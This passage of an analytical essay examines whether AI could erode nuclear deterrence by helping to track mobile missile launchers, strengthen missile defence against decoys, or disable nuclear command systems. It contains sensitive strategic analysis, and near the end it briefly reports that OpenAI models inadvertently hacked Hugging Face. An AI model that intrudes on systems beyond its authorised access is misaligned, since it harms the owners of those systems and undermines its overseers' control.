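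Dispersed crews make short moves and then wait in tunnels, sheds or woods, rather than driving constantly. They can cover the vehicles with netting, send out decoys and stay off the radio. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a Soviet project of the 1980s for an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked exactly like a common articulated truck. Hundreds of thousands of such trucks used Soviet highways, and analysts could not have identified the launchers among them in even the sharpest satellite photographs.

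To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker has to find every launcher, keep track of it and hit it soon after the last sighting. According to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), some launchers will be out of sight whenever the attacker decides to strike, so it has to start tracking them days or weeks earlier. The proposal treats the attacker's knowledge as a map of where launchers are likely to be, which becomes more precise when they are sighted and less precise when they move unseen.

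The area formula used for submarines shows how quickly a launcher's location becomes uncertain. Suppose a launcher drives away at 40 km/h after the last sighting, and one nuclear weapon destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest distance | Area it could be in | Weapons needed, open country | Weapons needed, single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | At least 2 | 2 |
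| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | At least 5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | At least 45 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 sq km | At least 178 | 14 |

To attack 50 launchers in open country after 30 minutes, the attacker would need at least 2,250 weapons, which is more than the United States has deployed. After 10 minutes it would need about 250. Knowing which road each launcher took would also reduce the number greatly.

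The delay between a satellite's pass and a strike includes the weapon's flight time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, while Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes. AI can shorten the time between the satellite's pass and the order to fire, but not the flight. The attacker would therefore do best to strike launchers while they are parked, or to have armed drones already overhead.

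### What AI adds to the search

AI can sort data much faster than human analysts. A neural network trained on images of launchers can check every picture a satellite takes, pick out the few suspicious vehicles and direct another sensor to look more closely. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, says radar, photography and AI already form a single targeting system with almost real-time global coverage. Pimpale's estimate is more modest. He says radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, as in the third row of the table.

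Recognising vehicles more accurately could make mobile missiles much easier to find. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among 200,000 heavy trucks, and the software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It will flag 99 launchers and about 2,000 ordinary trucks. If it mistakes only one truck in 10,000, there will be about 20 false alarms, few enough for other sensors to check.

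But the software has to learn from examples, and an opponent has little reason to provide good ones. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may not practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker can't be confident that its software would work in war. In a long conventional war the attacker could learn from its mistakes, but it would probably not have that chance before a nuclear war.

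AI could also predict where launchers will go. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), Paul Bracken compares the problem to commercial logistics. Just as Uber sends cars to the parts of a city it expects to be busy, an attacker could send drones and satellites to where it expects launchers. If prediction narrowed the possible locations to a tenth of the original area, the attacker would need about a tenth as many weapons. Prediction works best against crews with regular habits. A crew that chose its route at random would give the software little to learn from, although its need for suitable roads, fuel and hiding places would still limit where it could go.

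### From Iraq to Iran

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Tel Aviv from mobile launchers in its western desert, hoping to draw Israel into the Gulf War. The American-led coalition diverted hundreds of sorties to look for the launchers, which Breaking Defense, a defence news site, called "a largely fruitless effort". In a later study for the US Air Force, Stanley described great technical progress in attacking mobile missiles since the war, but thought coordination still had to improve.

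Austin Long and Brendan Green have argued that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to an attack on nuclear forces, because an attacker would prepare differently when much more was at stake. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 is a closer comparison. Israel had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggling drones into the country. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, but only tens in the next ones.

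This was a considerable success for a country with missile defences facing conventional warheads, but it would have been a disastrous result for a disarming strike, since by Israel's own count two-thirds of the launchers survived. If an attacker did equally well against 30 nuclear-armed launchers, 20 would be left. Some of their crews might be too frightened to come out and fire, but the attacker could not count on that.

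AI's role was larger in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000. They used the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled intelligence and command software powered by Palantir, an American data company. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

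AI targeting is therefore in use on a large scale, and it has not disarmed a much weaker country in nine months. This does not show how well AI finds launchers, because the 13,000 targets were of all kinds and Iran may have repaired or replaced some of what it lost. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the armed forces mainly use such systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible. A disarming strike would instead need a complete list of one kind of target.

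Both sides in the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States also used deception. *Not Only Missiles and Aircraft* (Wullman, 2026), an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, describes dummy targets and AI-altered satellite images.

### Could radar satellites follow every launcher?

Photographic satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which Fetter and Sankaran say occur together only about 30 per cent of the time over land. An attacker that wants to follow launchers continuously therefore needs radar. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, examined what continuous radar tracking would require.

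Radar satellites need different modes to track parked and moving launchers. Synthetic aperture radar can produce a detailed picture of a parked launcher, but its sharpest images cover only a small area. Another mode detects moving objects from the shift in the frequency of their echoes, but it loses a launcher that stops. The satellites therefore have to switch modes whenever any of the launchers parks or drives off.

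MacDonald built a set of linked models. He designed several satellite constellations and used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a situation many times with random variations, to estimate how well they would detect launchers. He then modelled the attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' locations and planned attacks that covered the possible locations with a pattern of explosions, similar to the method in the table above. To estimate how many satellites the attacker would need, he modelled attacks on a peer and a weaker opponent, both based on real nuclear forces.

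MacDonald estimated that tracking mobile missiles would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that several cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat the satellites. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable.

The simplest countermeasure is to move when no satellite is overhead. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can work out when these gaps will occur. In a ten-minute gap, it can drive almost 7 kilometres and hide again. After six such gaps, the launcher could be 40 kilometres from where the attacker last saw it. The attacker would then be in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table, even though its satellites were watching most of the time. In a Stanford talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that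 other scholars had underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly.

Lieber and Press's argument about North Korea assumes that satellite passes every 24 minutes, combined with drones and other aircraft, would be enough to track launchers there, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). At 40 km/h, however, a launcher can travel 16 kilometres between passes. Drones could fill these gaps only if they survived over North Korea and watched all the launchers.

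### Have cheaper satellites changed the answer?

Satellites have become much cheaper. The Space Shuttle put cargo into low orbit for about $65,000 a kilogram. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy does so for about $1,500, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that its successor, Starship, could do so for $500. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each.

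But according to Fetter and Sankaran, a small radar satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large ones in a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office. An attacker would therefore need about 100 small satellites, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total, to match one large one. Each additional large satellite would have cost about $1 billion. By this rough measure, the same radar coverage now costs between half as much as before and the same amount.

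Cheaper launches will not do much to lower the cost of a satellite network. Launching a hundred ICEYE satellites, which together weigh 8.5 tonnes, would cost only about $13 million at Falcon Heavy prices. Nearly all the cost is in the satellites, so the price will fall mainly if companies learn to mass-produce them, as they have with communications satellites. Those in the Iridium network of the late 1990s cost about $50 million each, while SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $250,000 and carry far more data.

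The budget analysts' figures imply that an attacker would need 88 large radars to image a given area 75 per cent of the time in enough detail to show objects a metre across. Matching them would take about 8,800 small satellites, which would cost $44 billion to $88 billion at today's prices. If mass production cut the satellites' price to a tenth, they would cost less than $9 billion. The United States could easily afford that, and AI might help to lower the price by speeding up design and manufacturing. The cost MacDonald estimates is therefore unlikely to protect mobile launchers for long.

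Pimpale thinks the United States could build continuous radar coverage today without any lead in AI. The country is developing satellites to track moving vehicles and plans to launch the first in 2028. If their coverage has no gaps, missile crews will no longer be able to hide by timing their moves.

The other countermeasures would still work against continuous coverage. Crews could use decoys or jammers, though jammers reveal their own positions. They could also drive under metal mesh, which blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves. If a launcher and four similar trucks enter a covered road and leave by different exits, the attacker has to follow all five. Pimpale estimates that a country could put up such covers in weeks or months, probably on a few hundred miles of remote government roads.

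The attacker would then turn to cameras, which can see through the mesh, so the defender would have to add opaque fabric. Lasers on satellites might detect escaping exhaust gases, although nobody has yet shown that they could pick out a single truck from orbit. To prevent this, the defender would need sealed tunnels or electric launchers. Pimpale observes that the result would resemble the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. The launchers might survive, but they would no longer be a cheap force that could hide on any road.

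Pimpale and MacDonald agree that simple countermeasures work. Pimpale worries about a window of vulnerability, when an attacker can find the launchers and the defender has not yet hidden them. This window could be dangerous if the attacker developed its satellites in secret, perhaps by disguising them as a communications network. However, the American programme is public, so Russia and China have years to prepare. A poorer country could also take the early steps, since mesh and fabric are cheap, but it might not be able to afford sealed tunnels.

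### Bracken's warning

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) argues that the search for these missiles has already become dangerous. Bracken, who teaches at Yale, writes that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their spending on finding moving targets, partly because none of them wanted to fall behind in military AI. He expects attackers to use AI to direct a combination of drone video, satellites, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informers, rather than rely on a single sensor to expose the launchers. During the Cold War, by contrast, satellites passed overhead only occasionally, and reports from agents were rare.

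This is a serious objection to relying on MacDonald's thesis, which is about radar. The Stanton Foundation proposal argues that only radar can search large areas at night and through cloud, so a country that defeats the radar defeats the whole system. But hacked phones and bribed officers can also provide information at night. Israel's success in 2025 owed a great deal to infiltration and smuggled drones, which is consistent with Bracken's account. However, such sources are easy to lose, because crews can leave their phones behind and commanders can change their codes. The attacker also needs information on nearly every launcher at once.

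Bracken also argues that tracking could do harm even if it never made a first strike possible. He thinks it could cause fears like those of Soviet leaders in the 1980s, who adopted more dangerous ways of operating their nuclear forces. American and British nuclear planners told him they were very worried about tracking and cyberattacks.

Bracken pays particular attention to the decision to disperse launchers, which makes them safer but can also look like preparation for war. He says no country has ever dispersed all its mobile missiles. An opponent that believes it can track the missiles may feel pressure to attack before they leave their garrisons. That risk may lead their owner to disperse them earlier, in a milder crisis. In his view, Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to recognise either danger.

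Bracken's argument is weaker when he uses China's build-up as evidence. In 2019 American intelligence expected China's arsenal to double within a decade, and he suggested that Chinese leaders might have understood how vulnerable their mobile missiles were becoming. The arsenal has since more than doubled, but China has also built hundreds of silos, which an attacker doesn't have to search for. Fear of American tracking may be one reason for the expansion, but the growth alone isn't enough to judge how important it was. Bracken notes that all three countries keep their tracking programmes highly secret, so his account is better evidence of what officials fear than of what their sensors can do.

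### Russia, China and North Korea

Russia has about 17 million square kilometres of territory, China 9.6 million and North Korea 120,000. Fewer than 100 of the 30-minute circles in the table would cover North Korea. Launchers can't use all of a country's territory, but Russian and Chinese crews have far more roads to choose from than North Korean crews do. Pimpale says that Russia and China deliberately run many patrol routes through mountains, which block radar from reaching the ground behind them. Both countries also have air defences that could shoot down most drones.

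The number of launchers also matters. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of ten, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 100.

Russia is in the strongest position, since it also has silos and missile submarines, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of these forces at once. China's position is less certain. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but he thought the huge American arsenal meant their survival was not guaranteed. CSIS has since modelled an American attack using detection probabilities from a 2020 study by Wu. Few launchers survived a peacetime attack. If China's forces were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survived,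 with fewer than 30 working warheads.

That result depends on Wu's detection probabilities and on his assumption that launchers would disperse to underground sites, which an attacker might already have located. If the crews moved as skilfully as MacDonald recommends, more launchers would probably survive. Bundy thought ten warheads would cause "a disaster beyond history", and even 30 would be three times that number. CSIS does not think the United States could safely exploit its advantage, partly because it would have to hold back much of its arsenal to deter Russia.

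North Korea is the most exposed of the three. It is small, and South Korea, its wealthy neighbour, has missiles and aircraft minutes away and is openly preparing to attack its launchers with non-nuclear weapons. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) describes South Korea's strategy. The part called Kill Chain, which the defence ministry revealed in 2012, is meant to detect preparations for a missile launch and destroy the launchers before they fire. A missile defence system would try to intercept any missiles that were still launched, and a plan announced in 2016 threatens the North Korean leadership with retaliation. In 2018 a new government dropped the name Kill Chain, but spending rose. South Korea planned to spend about $28 billion on these capabilities from 2020 to 2024, compared with about $7 billion in its plan for 2016 to 2020.

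Bowers and Hiim see this partly as insurance in case the United States abandons South Korea. Conventional weapons could let South Korea attack without starting a nuclear war itself, but they make the search harder. A nuclear weapon can destroy a launcher kilometres from where it explodes, while a conventional bomb has to land almost on top of it, so South Korea could not make up for poor tracking by bombarding a large area. It would also have to strike before North Korea fired, based on its own judgement that an attack was imminent.

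North Korea is adapting by making its missiles harder to destroy and to intercept. Bowers and Hiim warn that North Korea may also let lower-ranking commanders order a launch, which would increase the risk of unauthorised or accidental use. Its leaders would have little reason for restraint if they expected South Korea to kill them anyway. Its force is also growing. A 2023 RAND study, cited in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026), concluded that North Korea wants at least 300 to 500 nuclear weapons. If it put even a third of them on separate launchers, South Korea would have to find at least 100 vehicles.

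## Could AI make missile defence work?

Missiles that survive a first strike still have to get past the attacker's defences, which can stop a much larger share of them than of a full arsenal. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, and its rival can engage up to ten fired together, stopping each with 80 per cent probability. If the country fires all 100 at once, the defence stops about eight and about 92 arrive. If the rival first destroys 90 on the ground, it can engage all ten that remain, and on average only two arrive.

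Missile defence therefore threatens small arsenals most. A system that can engage ten missiles would hardly matter to Russia, which could fire hundreds, but it might stop most of the missiles North Korea had left after an attack. Even so, if the system has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten, it would need about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one.

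These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping every missile and a 20 per cent chance of stopping none, because the enemy's decoys fool every interceptor. Two missiles still arrive on average, but the chance that any arrive is only 20 per cent. A leader considering a first strike would want to know which kind of defence the country had, but could not find out by testing it against the country's own missiles.

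### Where a missile can be intercepted

A long-range missile's boost phase, when its engines burn, lasts about three to five minutes. Satellites can easily detect the flame, and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But an interceptor has to be close by to reach the missile in time.

During the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space, usually for about 20 minutes. The defender has more time, but it has to find small, cold objects and work out which are warheads. In the terminal phase, the warheads fall back through the atmosphere, where the air slows light decoys and exposes them. The defender then has only about a minute left, so each battery can protect only a limited area.

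The existing American defence against long-range missiles is designed to intercept them in midcourse. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* lists 44 interceptors as of 2021, 40 in Alaska and four in California. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a report by an American Physical Society panel, concludes that for the next 15 years the system could not reliably defend against more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles.

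Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* argues that neither this record nor the performance of other defences against Iranian ballistic missiles shows that a national American shield would work. Short-range rockets are much slower than intercontinental warheads and do not release decoys in space.

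### Telling warheads from decoys

Space has no air to slow a light object down, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Suppose ten surviving missiles each release one warhead and nine decoys. The defender has 40 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the object it is aimed at.

| Decoys the defence recognises | Objects left to shoot at | Interceptors per object | Warheads that get through, on average |
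|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | One each for 40 of them | 8 |
| 80 of the 90 | 20 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All 90 | 10 | 4 | 0.6 |

Better software could therefore do more for this defence than doubling the number of interceptors. A balloon may cool faster than a warhead or wobble differently, and AI could combine such faint differences from many radars and infrared sensors. It would also need sensors with a good view of the targets. CSIS's *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?* calculated in 2018 that 24 sensor satellites could keep every missile in sight of at least two of them throughout midcourse.

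The main obstacle is a lack of reliable data about the enemy's decoys. Osborn's *Industry pursues AI for Golden Dome homeland defense*, a report on contractors' plans, describes software that compares sensor data with a vast database to distinguish targets from decoys. An opponent can keep its best decoys out of that database by not testing them where American sensors can detect them. It can also disguise the warhead, for example by putting it inside a balloon like the empty ones used as decoys. If the software had a one-in-ten chance of mistaking each warhead for a decoy, there would be a 65 per cent chance of it missing at least one in an attack with ten warheads, however many interceptors the defender had.

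The opponent has a similar problem, since it can't test its decoys against the sensors and software they would have to fool. A poor country that has run few flight tests might find that its decoys don't work. But the attacker's doubt might be enough to deter it, as with China's early missiles.

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and co-chair of the Physical Society panel, argued in a 2026 talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, that the midcourse system had not yet been shown to reliably stop a realistic attack, despite decades of work and tens of billions of dollars. She expects that redirecting it against Russia and China would be costly and ineffective, and would encourage an arms race.

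### Interceptors in orbit

Destroying missiles in the boost phase would avoid most of the decoy problem. Russian and Chinese launch sites are too far inland for interceptors based on land or at sea, so the United States would have to put interceptors in orbit. But a satellite low enough to reach a rising missile circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and can't stay above one place, so nearly all the satellites in a constellation would be out of range when a missile takes off.

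Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimated how many interceptors different targets would require. They adapted a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990, when Teller was promoting a similar scheme. The number needed is

*n* × 4 × (*R* / (*vt* + *r*))² × sin *L*.

Here *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* is the Earth's radius, *v* is the interceptor's speed and *t* is the time it has to reach its target. The launch area has radius *r*, which slightly extends the zone from which an interceptor can reach a missile. The middle of the formula divides the Earth's surface area by the area of that zone, and sin *L* is the share of the surface that the satellites pass over if they must cover latitudes up to *L*.

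The time *t* is the missile's burn time minus the "release time", which the defender uses to detect the launch, identify it and assign an interceptor. Because the formula squares the distance an interceptor can travel, a small loss of time sharply raises the number of interceptors needed. With a release time of 30 seconds and interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres per second, a defence against four North Korean missiles would need about 410 interceptors if the missiles burned for 289 seconds, like the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 that North Korea tested in 2017. It would need about 1,140 if they burned for 186 seconds, like Russia's solid-fuelled Topol, and more than 5,600 if they burned for only 100 seconds.

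The table gives the study's results for interceptors of the same speed, which Lair and colleagues consider the most feasible. The North Korean case uses the 100-second missile, which is hypothetical.

| Missiles launched together | Time before interception is too late | Interceptors, 45-second release | 30-second release | 15-second release | Initial cost, 30-second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
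| 4 from a North Korean mobile base | 100 s | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 | $24 billion |
| 110 from China's Hami silo field | 190 s | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 | $118 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmats from silos | 345 s | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 | $11 billion |

These numbers are based on one interceptor per missile, so firing two at each would double them. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, and replacing them would cost a fifth of the initial price every year. The constellation for defending against Russia looks cheap partly because the model allows interception up to 100 seconds after the Sarmat's engines stop. By then the missile, which may carry ten warheads, could have released most of them.

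AI could help most directly by shortening the release time. The 15-second case assumes a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system. A 15-second release would need about a third fewer interceptors than a 30-second release against North Korea, 16 per cent fewer against China and 9 per cent fewer against Russia. It would also leave practically no time for a human decision, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

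An opponent could cancel this gain by building missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that making a solid-fuelled missile burn out in 100 seconds would add only 5 per cent to its weight. If China's silo missiles burned out that quickly, the United States would, by the formula, need about 130,000 interceptors with a 30-second release time. Cutting the release time to 15 seconds would reduce that only to about 91,000, more than three times as many as it would need against the present missiles with a 30-second release time.

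### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender must spend to neutralise an additional weapon, divided by what the attacker spent to add it. If the ratio is well above one, the attacker can overwhelm the defence for less than the defender would have to spend to keep up. The ratio is most informative when the two countries have similar wealth, since a country a thousand times richer than its opponent can afford a very high ratio.

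The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a shield matching President Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space* reports that the plan has 7,800 interceptor satellites so that 20 are always close enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles. The satellites would cost $743 billion over that period, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. Even if each extra missile cost the opponent $1 billion, the defender would spend about 74 times as much to counter it.

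Lair and colleagues estimate a much lower cost, a little over $1 billion for each Chinese missile, because they assume that an interceptor costs $1.3 million before launch. The budget office assumes an average of $22 million for each satellite. Lair and colleagues call their figure a best case and doubt that anyone will achieve it, since a current ship-launched interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, costs nearly $30 million. But they use today's launch price of about $4,200 a kilogram, while the budget office expects $500. Combining their interceptor cost with the budget office's launch price would cut the cost of a constellation against Chinese missiles from $118 billion to about $45 billion.

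The United States could afford that, so cost alone may not rule out such a defence for long. AI might help to design lighter interceptors and automate the factories, and some forecasters expect it to reverse the ratio. Lighter engines would be especially valuable for fast interceptors. In the FPRI model, a satellite with an 8-kilometre-per-second interceptor weighs 5,420 kilograms, compared with 715 kilograms for the 4-kilometre-per-second version. The faster interceptors would cut the Chinese constellation to about 7,100 satellites but raise its cost to $171 billion.

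### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump ordered the shield in January 2025 and at first put its cost at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, raised the official figure to $185 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Official Leading Golden Dome Raises Price by $10 Billion* (2026). He says the people making outside estimates misunderstand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

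The programme's first aim is narrower than that of Trump's order, which called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein said in September the priority was to stop a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a rogue state. The first stage will mainly connect existing systems. A second stage, due in 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

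DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November a Pentagon official gave summer 2028 as the target for Golden Dome's initial operation. The programme's deputy director said its command system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but the Pentagon has published few details. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. The Pentagon wanted another $17.1 billion through a one-off spending bill, but that bill now looks unlikely to pass. Senate appropriators have proposed adding $9.4 billion through the regular budget instead. Guetlein warned in August that the funding dispute put the programme at risk.

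Interceptors in orbit are still experimental. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Guetlein told lawmakers that if the boost-phase interceptors are not affordable, "we will not go into production" (Defense One, 2026). Without them, the budget office's version of the shield would cost $448 billion over 20 years, but it would lose its best way to deal with decoys.

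Obering (2026) argues in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* that a comprehensive shield is more achievable than it was in the 1980s, and points to the lives that missile defences saved in the recent war in the Middle East. Cheap launches and large satellite networks support the first point. The evidence from the war is weaker, because the missiles used there carried conventional warheads, and a defence against nuclear ones must not let even a few through.

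A defence of this size would also be hard to build in secret. Putting 27,319 of the lighter satellites into orbit would take more than 1,100 Falcon 9 launches, or about 200 launches of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes. AI could shorten the design work, but the country would still have to test the interceptors, build factories and launch the satellites while its opponents watched.

### Ways round a defence

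Opponents could use that time to build more missiles or to prepare attacks on the satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Lair and colleagues, estimated that destroying undefended interceptor satellites with small ground-launched rockets would cost about a fortieth as much as the satellites. Russia and China have tested anti-satellite missiles, though these were probably far more expensive than the rockets in the study. North Korea announced in February 2026 that it wanted weapons to attack satellites.

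An opponent could also fire cheap, unarmed missiles to use up interceptors, or launch all its missiles at once. But a large salvo may be difficult after suffering a first strike, because the surviving crews would have to coordinate through damaged communications. If they fired one at a time, the defence could deal with each missile separately.

Some missiles spread out their warheads early. Normally a single vehicle, the "bus", carries all of a missile's warheads after the engines stop and releases them in turn, so one hit on the bus can destroy several warheads. In 2017 Russia tested a design that gives each warhead its own small vehicle. Russia's Sarmat missile is meant to be able to approach the United States over the South Pole, away from most American radars and interceptors, although satellites above its silos might still hit it during launch.

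Hypersonic glide vehicles ride a rocket to high speed and then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. They fly too low for interceptors that work only in space, and the defender cannot predict their path the way it can predict a ballistic missile's. American defences against them were still in development in May 2025, according to *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense* (reproduced by USNI News, 2025). AI could help by updating the predicted path as the glider turns, but the interceptor would still need enough speed and fuel to follow it.

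Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Putin unveiled in 2018, would avoid missile defences. It is meant to cross an ocean underwater and detonate a nuclear warhead near an enemy coast. It would take far longer to arrive than a missile, so it is a poor weapon for a surprise attack, but the delay matters little for retaliation. Few small nuclear powers could build one. North Korea could more easily add missiles and decoys, or rely on its threat to Seoul, which a shield over the United States would not protect.

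## Could AI disable nuclear command systems?

A missile that survives a first strike and could get past the attacker's defences can't be used to retaliate unless its crew receives an order to fire. The nuclear command system has to deliver that order, perhaps after nuclear explosions have destroyed the capital and much of the equipment that connects leaders to their forces. An attacker that could block the order, or even delay it, might not have to find every submarine and mobile launcher.

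### From warning to launch

The American command system is the best documented. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that it has more than 150 component systems. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the main parts would work together during an attack.

| Step | Main equipment | Backup |
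|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Satellites that sense the heat of missile engines | Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere |
| Consult and decide | Pentagon command centre, with secure lines to the president and commanders | Mountain bunkers in Pennsylvania and Colorado; command aircraft |
| Send the order | Short encrypted messages, sent by satellite and several kinds of radio | Aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines |
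| Check the order and fire | Crews with sealed codes, at least two of whom must act | Aircraft that can launch silo missiles if the ground control centres are lost |

Intercontinental missiles may give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and missiles from a nearby submarine only a few minutes. Officers would use that time for a series of conference calls, first to assess the warning, then to bring in the president, and then to send any order.

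The American nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. Safeguards against unauthorised use can make retaliation harder. For example, most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, so a crew that doesn't receive the right code can't use them. The warning system must also detect real attacks without raising false alarms. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. The Defense Department then called for two independent sources of warning that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared.

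### Decapitation and delay

Decapitation means killing a country's leaders, or cutting them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. During the Cold War the United States kept a command aircraft in the air at all times in case the Soviet Union tried it. Evacuating the president was harder. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, held surprise evacuation exercises at the White House that revealed serious weaknesses in the plans.

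AI could help with physical attacks on the command system by tracking mobile command posts and aircraft or by guiding anti-satellite weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command posts especially quickly. The United States has made some of these attacks easier by clustering many important sites around Washington and Colorado Springs and relying on a few large warning satellites, which General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". It is now spreading its sensors over many more satellites. Better targeting would do little against the deepest bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground. An attacker may already know where they are, but even a direct hit with a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them.

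An attacker may gain a lot just by delaying the launch order. Suppose eight mobile launchers survive the first attack, and the attacker then finds and destroys half of those remaining every hour. If the order reaches the crews in ten minutes, about seven launchers can fire. If it takes three hours, only one is left on average, and there is a 34 per cent chance that none is. In the formula *N* × *s* × *c* × (1 − *d*), disabling the command system reduces *c*, the chance that the order gets through. Delaying the order can also reduce *s*, the fraction of weapons that survive.

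Delay would be most damaging to a country that planned to launch its silo missiles on warning, because incoming warheads could destroy the missiles if the launch were ten minutes late. It would matter much less for missiles on a submarine that nobody could find.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani, thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way AI could threaten nuclear command systems, but also the most uncertain. Governments keep the design of these systems secret, so outsiders cannot say how many weaknesses the systems have. But AI's ability to find weaknesses in other systems improved very quickly in 2026.

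In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Krishnan (2026) reports in the War on the Rocks article *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* that within 24 hours the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in a widely used operating system. In July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities at first.

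AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, which command systems use to keep orders secret and prove they are genuine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. Each said it had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

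Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had said that the discoveries affected some current cryptography but were not an "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most secret government and military systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum encryption, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported for the news site The Record.

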